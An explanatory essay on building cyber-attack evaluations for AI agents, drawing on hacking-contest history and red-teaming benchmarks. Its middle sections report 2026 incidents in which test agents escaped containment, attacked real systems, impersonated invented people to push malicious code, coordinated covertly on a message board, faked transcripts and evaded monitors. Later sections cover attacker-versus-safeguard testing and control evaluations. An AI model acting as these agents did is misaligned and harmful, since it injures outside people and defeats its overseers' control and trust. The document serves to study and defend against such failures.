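Most competitions let a team keep the points it earns from a flaw the author didn't plant. The iCTF has few rules, but it bans denial of service, which means overloading a machine or network until it stops responding. In 2017, one team had its own software running on nearly all of the 317 teams' machines, which is close to the goal of an attack-defense competition. It then broke the rules by using those machines to flood another team with connections.

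ExploitGym is stricter about the method and counts a flag only if another AI agent reads the record of the run and concludes that the attack used the assigned flaw. An agent that uses an easier flaw in the same program fails. This rule suits a test of whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, but an agent that fails this way has done nothing alarming, since it attacked the program it was told to attack.

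Evaluators need to judge separately whether an agent used the skill being tested and whether it stayed within the permitted systems and actions. An agent that breaks into the grading server might show more skill than the task requires, but the evaluator should still stop the run.

### Rules of conduct and built-in limits

Dougherty's *Making a Game of Network Security* describes a student contest at Northeastern University that also banned denial of service but had few other rules. The administrators could deduct points from a team or expel it for behavior they considered "unsportsmanlike." They watched the network traffic, and teams could report each other through a web form. Dougherty writes that violations were rare because most contestants understood the spirit of the game.

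In the 2017 iCTF, the router that connected the teams stopped working after 18 hours. The organizers suspected a denial-of-service attack but couldn't persuade the team responsible to stop, so they ended the 24-hour contest early. The router's built-in limit didn't prevent the failure because it capped how many connections a team could start per second, but not how many it could hold open. The attack left connections open until the router could accept no more. The organizers had rehearsed an attack by 249 machines on a single machine, but they had used a different kind of traffic.

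Other limits in that contest didn't depend on anyone's cooperation. The game ran on a private network, so attacks couldn't reach outside systems. The scoring database was on a separate part of the network that the teams' machines couldn't contact, and the firewall rules were kept outside those machines. Trickel and colleagues explain that teams had full control of their machines, so the organizers had to treat every machine as hostile. Evaluators should treat an agent's machine the same way, because an agent that takes control of it can switch off any restriction the machine enforces on itself.

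### AISI's open internet access

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with some of the developers' safety filters turned off. It gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and AISI wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. They later found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organizations.

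Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people and planted instructions for other AI tools to find. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found the notes and reused its accounts. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

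In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. The prompts also didn't forbid the agents from deceiving people or using the internet for anything beyond downloads. AISI had not thought such rules were clearly necessary for models that had undergone alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably.

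Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI hadn't restricted network access, and called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, which none of them tried to break into, but the sandbox didn't protect anyone on the internet.

AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task is correctly described and can be solved by the intended route. It is auditing past evaluations for similar behavior.

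### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That same month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, intending each to work alone and without internet access. METR, working with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had made contact with each other through an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agent that set up the board had concluded that its task had no legitimate solution.

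Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without attacking anything. However, they had read ExploitGym's paper and expected a judge to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI wasn't using a judge, but this expectation influenced the agents' behavior for days. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's account puts more weight on a search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since Greenblatt lists both motives and says that learning about the scoring was the more common one.

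Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On average, each came up about 47 times as often as each of the other tasks. Working time may explain some of this, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work, and agents spend longer on hard tasks.

The agents had been told to use only the assigned flaw, and METR found that they recognized the attack as out of scope, so unclear instructions don't explain it. OpenAI also missed a warning on June 27, when its monitoring flagged suspicious network activity from an earlier ExploitGym run and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it.

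METR's counts are approximate. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the agents made mistakes. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators would examine.

### Anthropic's accidental internet access

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. All four happened in hacking tasks built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

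Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated or tried to hide what they had done.

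In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on these statements. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% as real. Part of this difference may be Anthropic's fault, since the original model had been given the false statement that there was no internet and the fresh copies had not.

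Mythos 5's behavior in another experiment is harder to excuse. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route.

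The three cases differed in how the agents reached the internet and how long it took anyone to notice.

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake |
| Limits in the instructions | No ban on deceiving people | Use only the assigned flaw | No list of permitted systems |
| Time to discovery | 3 days | 11 days | About 7 months for the oldest incident |

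### Which limits hold against machines

Clear instructions reduce violations but don't prevent all of them. In the AISI test of GPT-6 Astra described earlier, 0.4% of runs went out of bounds even with the clearer wording. At that rate, an evaluator should expect about 40 violations in 10,000 runs.

Instructions can also lose their effect during a run. Anthropic replayed parts of the 1,881-action run from the Mythos 5 incident, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These replays began near points where the model had already gone wrong, so a rule given at the start of a new run may work better, but evaluators shouldn't rely on it.

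Built-in limits are safer because they don't depend on the agent's choices. Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented its incidents. OpenAI had isolation, but its agents found a previously unknown weakness. OpenAI concludes that each protection needs independent backups and that organizations should keep using their own AI agents to test whether the protections still work.

Monitoring is one such backup, but its effectiveness depends on its design. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that could block actions live caught the behavior reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that it was in a simulation. An alarm triggered by contact with an unapproved address would not have this weakness.

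### Why a run that leaves the test doesn't count

A run that goes outside the test is a safety problem, and it no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to test. A flag obtained elsewhere isn't evidence that the agent broke into the target, and an agent that runs out of time after spending two days attacking another company might have been able to solve the task.

In AISI's test, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds. If each of those runs could have passed or failed had the agent stayed in bounds, the model's success rate is uncertain by up to 21 percentage points. Excluding them could make the model look better than it is, because agents may go out of bounds most often on the tasks they find hardest.

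Contact between agents also makes test results less reliable. Statistical estimates usually treat runs as independent, but OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and gave each other work. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR also found that agents had faked parts of at least 96 transcripts. The fakes it found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

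### What tight limits might hide

Real attackers deceive people, tamper with public software and use whatever they find online. A test that prevents all this could underestimate what an agent would do for a criminal. An evaluator can include these methods without real victims by providing stored copies of tools and web pages, a private software library, and simulated employees for the agent to deceive.

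Competition organizers have long faced this problem. Dougherty let players use the web and one remote-login service so they could research attacks and download tools, and blocked all other traffic to the internet. He warns that loose rules could let players attack outsiders, while strict ones could block legitimate techniques. His filter also couldn't check what players sent through the channels it allowed.

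The 2026 incidents revealed things that contained tests had missed. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this serious, and AISI hadn't expected it either. But AISI still can't say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and the outcome of AISI's most serious case depended partly on how alert a stranger was. Such a run would be hard to repeat under the same conditions, and the people the agent targeted never agreed to take part.

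Anthropic has since built simulated tests, including a hacking task whose only solution is out of scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30%. A task with no solution within scope can therefore be useful if it is designed that way on purpose and the agent can't leave the simulation. The newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so these rates may not apply to real targets. This uncertainty is a drawback of containment. Evaluators can reduce it by making the simulation richer, but they shouldn't do so by letting agents practice on other people's systems.

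### A pre-flight checklist

1. Run a reference attack on every task from the agent's own machine, with the agent's tools, permissions and network access. Score tasks without a working attack separately.
2. Run the checker on untouched copies of the services, with as many running at once as in the real test.
3. Confirm that breaking into one service doesn't expose the flags of the others.
4. Compare the prompt with the actual setup. Every statement about the network, the targets and the available solution should be true.
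5. List the permitted systems and the forbidden actions, including contact with real people, and repeat the list during long runs.
6. Give the agent a way to stop and report a broken task, and test that it works.
7. Have a person and a capable agent try to reach the internet, the scoring database and other runs from inside a copy of the test that contains nothing sensitive.
8. Cap the length of each run, the rate of new connections and the number open at once.
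9. Set up live alerts for unapproved addresses, and name someone who is on duty and can stop every run.
10. Decide how to score a run that leaves the test before seeing any results.

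## Choosing the opponents

A defender's score depends on who attacks it. An evaluator can run the same reference attacks against every contestant or pit contestants against opponents who study them and change tactics. The Cyber Grand Challenge scored defense mainly against reference attacks in its qualifying event and entirely against live rivals in its final.

### One defender, different attackers

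Reference attacks are the same for every defender, and an evaluator can run them again next year. But they break easily, because an attack script often relies on where code and data are in a program's memory, and almost any change to the program can move them. The script then fails even though the flaw is still there. A live opponent can fix a broken script, but the defender's score then depends on how good that opponent is.

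Suppose a defender runs ten services with one flaw each and scores a point for every service that nobody breaks into. A weak attacker can exploit three of the flaws and never revises a failed attack, while a strong attacker can exploit nine and keeps revising.

| Defender | Reference attacks on all ten flaws | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs six flaws | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Rearranges memory, repairs nothing | 10 | 10 | 1 |
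| Does nothing | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The defender that repairs six flaws scores 9 against the weak attacker and 6 against the strong one. A defender that does nothing scores 7 against the weak attacker, so scores against different attackers can rank it above the one that made repairs. A defender that uses a trick instead of repairing anything gets full marks against the reference attacks, and only the strong attacker exposes it. However, results against the strong attacker are hard to compare with those from a contest that used a different attacker.

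The Cyber Grand Challenge final was closer to the weak column, since the machines broke into only 20 of 82 services. Teams had to guess in advance how many services would be broken into. Price and colleagues describe one machine that generally replaced a service only after a break-in, and two others that replaced many services whether or not anyone had attacked them. Teams didn't have to guess in the qualifier, because they knew that a working attack would hit every program.

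The organizers also tried to make scores repeatable when a round was replayed with the same inputs, for instance by fixing the starting values of their random number generators. This reduces noise, but even a perfectly repeatable score measures how one machine performed against only six particular rivals.

### A private copy for every team

In 2008, the iCTF's organizers had teams attack a fictional terrorist group's network instead of each other. Childers, Boe and colleagues describe in *Organizing Large Scale Hacking Competitions* how they gave each of 39 teams its own copy of the four-machine network. Teams had to break into a web server, then into either a financial or a development server, and finally defuse a virtual bomb on the last machine. Firewall rules that the teams couldn't control kept them from interfering with each other.

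Cyber ranges work much like this today. Every contestant meets the same obstacles, so one team's progress doesn't reflect another team's skill. But no opponent reacts, so a noisy attack works as well as a quiet one, and the contest can't measure defense.

The organizers wanted to know how each team had broken in, so they planned to read the reports themselves. They hoped software would help with the judging, but it was untested and soon had problems. About ten organizers then had to deal with a large number of emailed attacks. Teams that waited too long for an answer wrote again, which added to the backlog. The contest still had a clear winner, because one team defused its bomb with minutes to spare.

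In another mishap, the organizers named the game's terrorists Softerror.com without checking whether the name was taken, and a team wrote to ask whether it should attack the real website. The game ran on a private network, so no attack reached that site. In one of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, but no private network separated it from the real company's systems, and it didn't ask whether to attack them.

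Even contestants who never attack each other can affect each other's scores. In the 2009 iCTF, 56 teams competed to take over the browsers of 1,024 simulated users. The final score was 25m/M + 50b/B + 25l/L, where m, b and l were a team's points for stolen money, hijacked computers and side puzzles, and M, B and L were the highest totals any team reached. A team whose m was half of M got 12.5 points for stolen money. If M had been twice as large, the same team would have got 6.25 for the same work. To compare agents across years, an evaluator should divide by a fixed maximum instead.

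### When rivals can read the patches

Consensus evaluation instead lets opponents read each other's patches. Legitimate Business Syndicate borrowed the format from the Cyber Grand Challenge for DEF CON's contests in 2016 and 2017.

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, inspection led to decoys and back doors, but Price and colleagues found no machine exploiting an accidental mistake in a rival's patch. This is weak evidence that the patches were sound, because the machines couldn't exploit most of the flaws the organizers had planted and were unlikely to do better with subtler ones.

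Human players made more use of the chance to inspect patches. Genovese describes an "explosion" in the number of programs that teams had to analyze. If 15 teams each replace a service twice, there are 30 new versions to read. Players said the 2017 struggle over shellcode on the Rubix service, described earlier, felt like a game against people.

Legitimate Business Syndicate also found that public patches worked very well with its rule that a team kept all the points for an attack nobody else had. This makes sense because a good patch spreads quickly when everyone can copy it, and an attacker then needs something new. Teams could also download recordings of network traffic every five minutes to study the attacks used against them.

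The lesson for testing AI safeguards is to show the attacker the defense. Otherwise, a safeguard may resist an attacker only because the attacker doesn't know how it works, and real attackers may find out. Reading 30 versions of a program exhausts a human team, but an AI attacker can do it much more easily.

### Security Arena

The Security Arena competition matched many attackers against many defenders. In each of its 21 scenarios, the defender was a language model with a job, and the attacker wrote part of the material it worked on. In one scenario, the defender decided which papers a conference accepted, and the attacker wrote the authors' reply to the reviewers. The attacker won if the defender accepted a paper whose scores were too low.

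Participants entered 21 attackers and 20 defenders, and the organizers added one of each. All teams used the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and could compete only through the instructions and software they built around it. Each attacker was scheduled to face every defender from another team twice on each scenario, with up to ten tries per battle. Jain and colleagues report that attackers won 3,439 of the 17,584 battles in which the defender didn't crash, or about 20%. The best attacker's success rate was 23.3 percentage points above the worst attacker's.

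In this format, all defenders face nearly the same attackers, so their ranking is reasonably fair. But the 20% figure depends on which 22 attackers took part, and stronger ones would have raised it against the same defenders.

Jain and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which three commercial models, all since superseded, took turns attacking and defending. The table shows how often the attacker won within 15 tries. Each figure comes from 105 battles.

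| Attacker | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

An evaluator would find Gemini as safe as GPT-5.4 if GPT-5.4 were the only attacker, but more than three times as vulnerable if Gemini were the attacker.

The gap can be much wider on a single task. In a follow-up on the conference scenario, GPT-5.4 never got Gemini to accept the paper in 20 battles. Opus succeeded in 11 of 20, and Gemini succeeded against itself in 15. A test that used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have missed this weakness. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacking model can miss attacks because it is unable to write them or refuses to.

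Using several attackers helps. Against Gemini, the best single attacker found 24 different successful inputs, while all three together found 53. But the three fought three times as many battles, and nobody ran the best attacker three times as long to see how much of the gain came from variety.

### Tries, memory and instructions

The conditions an attacker works under, such as how many tries it gets, matter as much as which attacker it is. If Jain and colleagues had counted only the first try of each battle, Opus and GPT-5.4 would never have lost as defenders, and Gemini would have lost 1% of the time. After 15 tries, their loss rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. The rates were still rising when the battles ended, so more tries could have raised them further.

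Extra tries help an attacker only if it learns from them. On three scenarios, attackers given 15 tries won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and none when they could not.

Small changes to the attacker's instructions can have an even larger effect. In another experiment, Opus attacked defenders that kept no memory between tries. When its instructions described this correctly, it won 31 of 54 battles. When they were written as if the defender would remember the conversation, it won 2 of 54. The defenders were the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the second result might have called them secure.

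Giving the defender a memory also affected the results. When the attacker kept its original instructions, its wins fell from 31 to 17. An evaluator should therefore match the defender's memory to the product's. For example, a help desk that opens a new chat for every visitor lets attackers try again without the defender remembering their earlier attempts.

### How quickly recorded attacks go stale

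Jain and colleagues also tested what happens when an evaluator reuses successful attacks. They replayed each of 62 winning message sequences three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of replays against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% of replays against the other two.

So a third of the replays failed even against the same model. Some of these failures may be due to a stricter test of success, and some to models not answering the same way every time. The drop for other models is the bigger problem for anyone building a fixed set of attacks, because low success on a new model may only mean that the attacks suit an older one.

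Attacks also transferred unevenly between models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A recorded set of attacks is unfair to the model it was recorded against. Of the 62 sequences, 38 had been recorded against Gemini, and 60.8% of all replays against Gemini succeeded. Excluding those 38 sequences, the rate was 40.3%.

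### Separating the attack, the defense and the target

When an attack on an AI system fails, the safeguard may have stopped it, the model behind the safeguard may have refused on its own, or the attack may have had no chance of working. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform meant to tell these cases apart. An attacking program sends a message, and a defending program blocks it, lets it through or rewrites it. If the defender blocks the message, the platform still sends it to the target model and has a judge score the reply, but never delivers that reply, so the evaluator learns what the attack would have achieved. The target holds made-up secrets, such as account numbers, so that the judge can tell whether a reply leaks one of them or contains something the model invented.

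In one run of 30 rounds, a minimal defense that asked a model a single yes-or-no question about each message had a perfect record even though it blocked nothing, because the target refused all 30 attacks on its own. Shen and colleagues therefore also report a rate that credits a defense only for rounds in which it blocked or altered something, and this defense scored zero on that measure.

The choice of target can hide the difference between a good defense and a poor one. The next table shows how many of 30 attacks succeeded against two defenses, each backed by a large or a small model. The first defense checks messages and replies in three stages, and the second uses the single question.

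| Defense | Target: small Mistral model | Target: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages, large model | 0 | 1 |
| Three stages, small model | 0 | 0 |
| One question, large model | 19 | 0 |
| One question, small model | 21 | 0 |

Measuring a safeguard requires a target that would fail without it. The three-stage defense is clearly better than the single question when the target is the Mistral model, but with Gemini the single question looks at least as good, because Gemini hardly ever revealed anything.

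Each result comes from a single run, and Shen and colleagues had to work out from request logs which models had served as targets. Three runs of another pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, so small differences mean little. The gap between 0 and 21 is too large to explain by variation between runs.

Crediting a defense only for rounds it blocked or altered still gives full credit to one that blocks every message, even if the target would have refused them all. In a six-round run, another defense blocked every attack and scored 100%, but that doesn't show that any of the six would have succeeded without it. A better measure would be the share of attacks stopped by the defense, counting only those that succeed on the undefended target. ACEA already collects most of the data this needs, except when the defender rewrites a message, because the original then never reaches the target.

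### Ties and weak opponents

Draws between AI agents are hard to interpret, as in the 23 matches described earlier. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report another set of matches in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. A model called alias1 played against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches on ten machines, with one attacking and one defending agent on each side.

| Opponent | alias1 won | Tied | alias1 lost |
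|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Nine of the 20 matches were ties, which made ties the most common result but not the majority that one of the paper's captions suggests. The same caption treats the ties as a sign that the models had comparable abilities. But two attackers that can't get in will tie however different their defenders are, and the paper calls the lack of successful attacks its most striking observation. Running reference attacks on both sides' machines after each tied match would have helped show which side had defended better.

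The paper also compares complete agent products on two easy machines. Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, makes both alias1 and CAI, the agent software that ran it. CAI with alias1 averaged 69.6% of the points over four matches. Readers can work out the result of each match from the opponents' shares.

| Opponent | Opponent's share of points | CAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.6% | 57.4% |
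| Codex | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemini CLI | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen Code | 13.6% | 86.4% |

CAI averaged 57.4% against the two stronger opponents, and including the two weaker ones raised that average by 12 points. The paper's headline claim, that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as much as the next best agent, is based on an uneven comparison between CAI's best scores from four matches and the scores each opponent earned in its only match. CAI scored about 1.35 times as much as Claude Code in their match.

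### People as a yardstick

Readers can easily understand a comparison with human teams. The cleanest recent one comes from NeuroGrid, a jeopardy competition that Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best AI teams worked three to four times as fast as the best human teams, but a human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

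That last result overstates the humans' advantage, because there were eight times as many human teams as AI teams, and the best of 958 will usually beat the best of 120 even if the two groups are equally good. The 3.2 ratio is skewed in the AI teams' favor, because a large open contest attracts many beginners. Hack The Box also says the AI teams had human oversight, so neither figure compares people with machines working alone. The models are also now a year old.

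Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams shows how quickly the teams available for comparison with AI agents are changing. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* puts the median time to a solution at 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26.1 hours in 2024. The challenges also changed, so AI may not be the main cause of these improvements. The agents' own accounts earned only 4.6% of the points, and strong teams may have been the first to adopt agents.

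In July 2026, an AI entrant reached the final of Codegate, a hacking contest in Seoul, and placed 18th in the general division. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) presents this as a sign that AI hasn't yet overtaken human strategy and judgment, but also says that combining several AI models was decisive for winning the contest. The AI entrant therefore lost to people who were using AI, so we don't know how it would have done against people working without it.

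Some organizers now score AI and No-AI entries separately. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) describes a contest run by Hackfest in Canada that had a scoreboard for each. If the organizers can enforce the split, the No-AI scoreboard gives evaluators a human baseline, which is becoming hard to find. Results from before AI agents are a poor replacement because the models' training data may include solutions to those challenges.

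### Combining fixed and adaptive opponents

Reference attacks and adaptive opponents are most useful together. A defender that stops every reference attack but loses to an adaptive attacker has probably blocked particular scripts without repairing the flaws. One that does badly against both has a more basic problem. Price and colleagues had second thoughts about leaving reference attacks out of the final, which also supports using both.

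To compare results over time, an evaluator can reuse the same attacker instead of the same attacks. The attacker's model, instructions, memory and number of tries stay the same every year, but it writes new attacks for each defender. The model should be open, because companies change and withdraw the models they host. As defenders improve, the old attacker will stop winning, so the evaluator needs to add a stronger one and run both for a while to make their results comparable. Saved attacks are still useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned.

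*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) takes a similar approach with programming games. It uses 1,920 programs that people wrote for 12 games in a university competition, each with a fixed rating. An AI agent writes a program, chooses opponents for up to 128 practice games, studies the recordings and revises the program. It can also request up to 16 evaluations against all the programs for a game. The best agent, Opus 5.5 with Claude Code, reached first place in six of the 12 games.

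Because the old programs never change, next year's agents can face exactly the same opponents. But an agent can find and exploit predictable behavior in them, and no one revises those programs in response. First place against them is therefore a weaker achievement than first place in the original contest, where rivals were also revising their programs.

A red-team evaluator should first show that the attacker can win by running it with the safeguard off, then run it with the safeguard on and report both success rates. If the attacker fails in both conditions, the test provides no evidence about the safeguard. Even if it wins only with the safeguard off, 36 failures in a row with the safeguard on could plausibly occur with a true success rate of almost 10%, and a better attacker's rate could be higher.

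In control evaluations, the attacker stands in for an AI agent that is working against its own developers. That agent may know the monitoring system well and have months to look for a gap, so a test attacker that has never seen the monitor's code and gets one try is a poor substitute. The model playing the attacker may also refuse the role or deliberately hold back, which would make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Evaluators should give the model the monitor's code, a memory of earlier attempts and many tries, and have skilled people attack the same system. If the people get through where the model didn't, the model's failures are not good evidence that the safeguard works.

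## Deciding how realistic the test must be

Even a test with a strong, adaptive attacker proves little if the system under attack is nothing like a real one. But realism takes more resources and makes results harder to interpret, so an evaluator should add only as much as is necessary to support the claim. It helps to decide five things separately: how large the system is, whether its software is real, how long the agent has, whether anyone defends the system, and what an attacker loses by being noticed.

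### Five separate choices

The first choice is the size of the network, because it changes the kind of work the agent has to do. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute began building whole networks instead of puzzles. A typical puzzle runs in a few containers (small isolated environments) that can all reach each other, so one scan finds them all. On a company network, an attacker has to explore, abandon leads that go nowhere, and remember that a document on one machine described another. Contests leave much of this out because it is boring, but Ghanem thinks it is valuable to measure. When an agent fails partway through a long attack, though, the evaluator may not know which skill it lacked.

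Testing on real software lets an evaluator make claims about products people use. Most puzzles run on Linux, but AISI wanted Windows because company networks use it. However, nobody knows every flaw in real software, so an evaluator can't say what the agent missed. With an invented program, the evaluator at least knows which flaws the author planted.

A failure is more meaningful when the agent has had more time, since an agent that stops after an hour might have succeeded in ten. Longer tests also cost more and have more chances to break.

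If defenders respond during a test, an evaluator can claim that a successful attack works against resistance. However, human defenders differ in skill and learn from one run to the next, which makes runs hard to compare. AI defenders would be more consistent. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a May contest in which one defending team consisted entirely of AI agents. The agents couldn't match experienced professionals or the best students, though newer models may do better.

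A test can penalize an attacking agent for being noticed even if nobody is on duty, because an alarm can trigger the penalty. An automatic penalty is cheap and works the same way in every run, but it tests whether the agent can avoid one particular alarm, which may be easier than avoiding a suspicious person.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge's tiny operating system

DARPA chose a controlled test over a realistic one. It built an operating system called DECREE, which gave programs only seven system calls (requests to the operating system), while Linux has more than 300. A program could send data, receive it, wait for it, obtain memory, release memory, get random numbers and stop. It couldn't save files, so none of its data remained after it ended.

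This made exact scoring much easier. No functional test could leave behind data that affected the next, so the organizers could run thousands of them and expect the same results each time. Because programs could do so little, the referee could define a successful attack precisely. DECREE programs used a format that ordinary computers couldn't run, so an attack that escaped the contest would have been useless elsewhere. None of the systems attacked in the 2026 incidents had that protection.

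The simplicity also excluded many common problems, such as a website that lets visitors open private files or a flaw that appears only when two programs change the same record. The programs were so small that the organizers had to pad some of them. A good score was therefore evidence that a machine could find and repair memory errors in small programs, but not that it could protect a company's server.

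DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge compromised by planting flaws in real programs, so it had to ban comparing the code with the public original. DECREE's programs didn't need this rule because they were invented.

### Attacking at the right moment

In most contests, a flag is worth the same whenever a team steals it. The iCTF's organizers, Doupé and colleagues, made their December 2010 contest more complicated because they wanted the value of an attack to depend on what the victim was doing. An attack on a phone system, for example, does more harm during an important meeting than when nobody needs the phones.

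The 72 teams all attacked Litya, a fictional rogue state with ten vulnerable services. Litya was carrying out four missions, and the organizers sent the teams a diagram of each one the day before. A mission moved to a new stage every minute or two, and some stages relied on particular services. In a cargo mission, two services were active during the "Ship" stage and a different one during "Validate Cargo". Teams earned points for a flag from an active service and lost the same number for a flag from an inactive one. Each flag contained a protected record of when the organizers had created it and whether the service was active, so a program could score it.

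The organizers published only the name of each mission's latest transition, such as T1, and not the stage the mission had reached. Some names appeared more than once. Teams had to trace the transitions on the diagrams to work out what to attack.

If a team's traffic triggered the intrusion detection system, the firewall cut it off for ten minutes unless the team paid a bribe in game money. Staying connected also cost 6 units a minute, so the starting balance of 1,000 would have lasted less than three hours of an eight-hour game. Teams earned more by solving puzzles. They knew exactly how the detection system was configured and could predict whether an attack would trigger it. This was fair, but it gave them an advantage that real attackers rarely have.

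The teams that broke in mostly understood the missions. Of the 872 flags they submitted, 153 (17.5%) came from inactive services. The easiest service, MostWanted, was active for 64 of the roughly 140 steps in which teams could score. A team that ignored the missions would therefore have lost points on it more than half the time, but only 17% of MostWanted flags came while it was inactive.

Doupé and colleagues also proposed a measure of how effective an attacker is:

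Effectiveness = ∫ A(C − D) dt ÷ ∫ A\*(C − D) dt

C is how important the service is at that moment, and D is the expected damage to the attacker, for example from being discovered. A is 1 while the attacker is attacking and 0 otherwise. A\* is the same value for an ideal attacker, who attacks whenever C exceeds D. The winning team, Plaid Parliament of Pwning, achieved 42 of a possible 64 on MostWanted, or 66%. In this contest, the organizers set D to 1 when a service was inactive and 0 when it was active, so the measure did not account for the alarm. An evaluator of AI agents could include the risk of detection in D, but would have to decide how much damage to assign to a detection.

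The extra realism caused problems. The website that announced the transitions became very slow as soon as the game started, and nobody submitted a flag for the first four and a half hours. The scoreboard showed teams the wrong reasons for losing their connections, because the organizers had tested it separately from the firewall and the alarm. They had also planted a back door in the machines they gave to teams, partly as a joke. One team used it to submit flags from inactive services through another team's machine, and the victim finished last with −3,300 points.

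Low scores were also hard to interpret. Thirty-three teams never submitted a flag, although 69 of the 72 solved at least one puzzle. A team with no flags may have failed to break into anything, or may have broken in but not understood the diagrams. An evaluator who copies this design should also run each agent without the missions, to check whether a low score comes from poor hacking or poor timing.

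### The Last Ones

AISI built cyber ranges to resemble the systems it was worried about. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, using skills such as credential theft and reverse engineering. The attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. Runs have had budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes.

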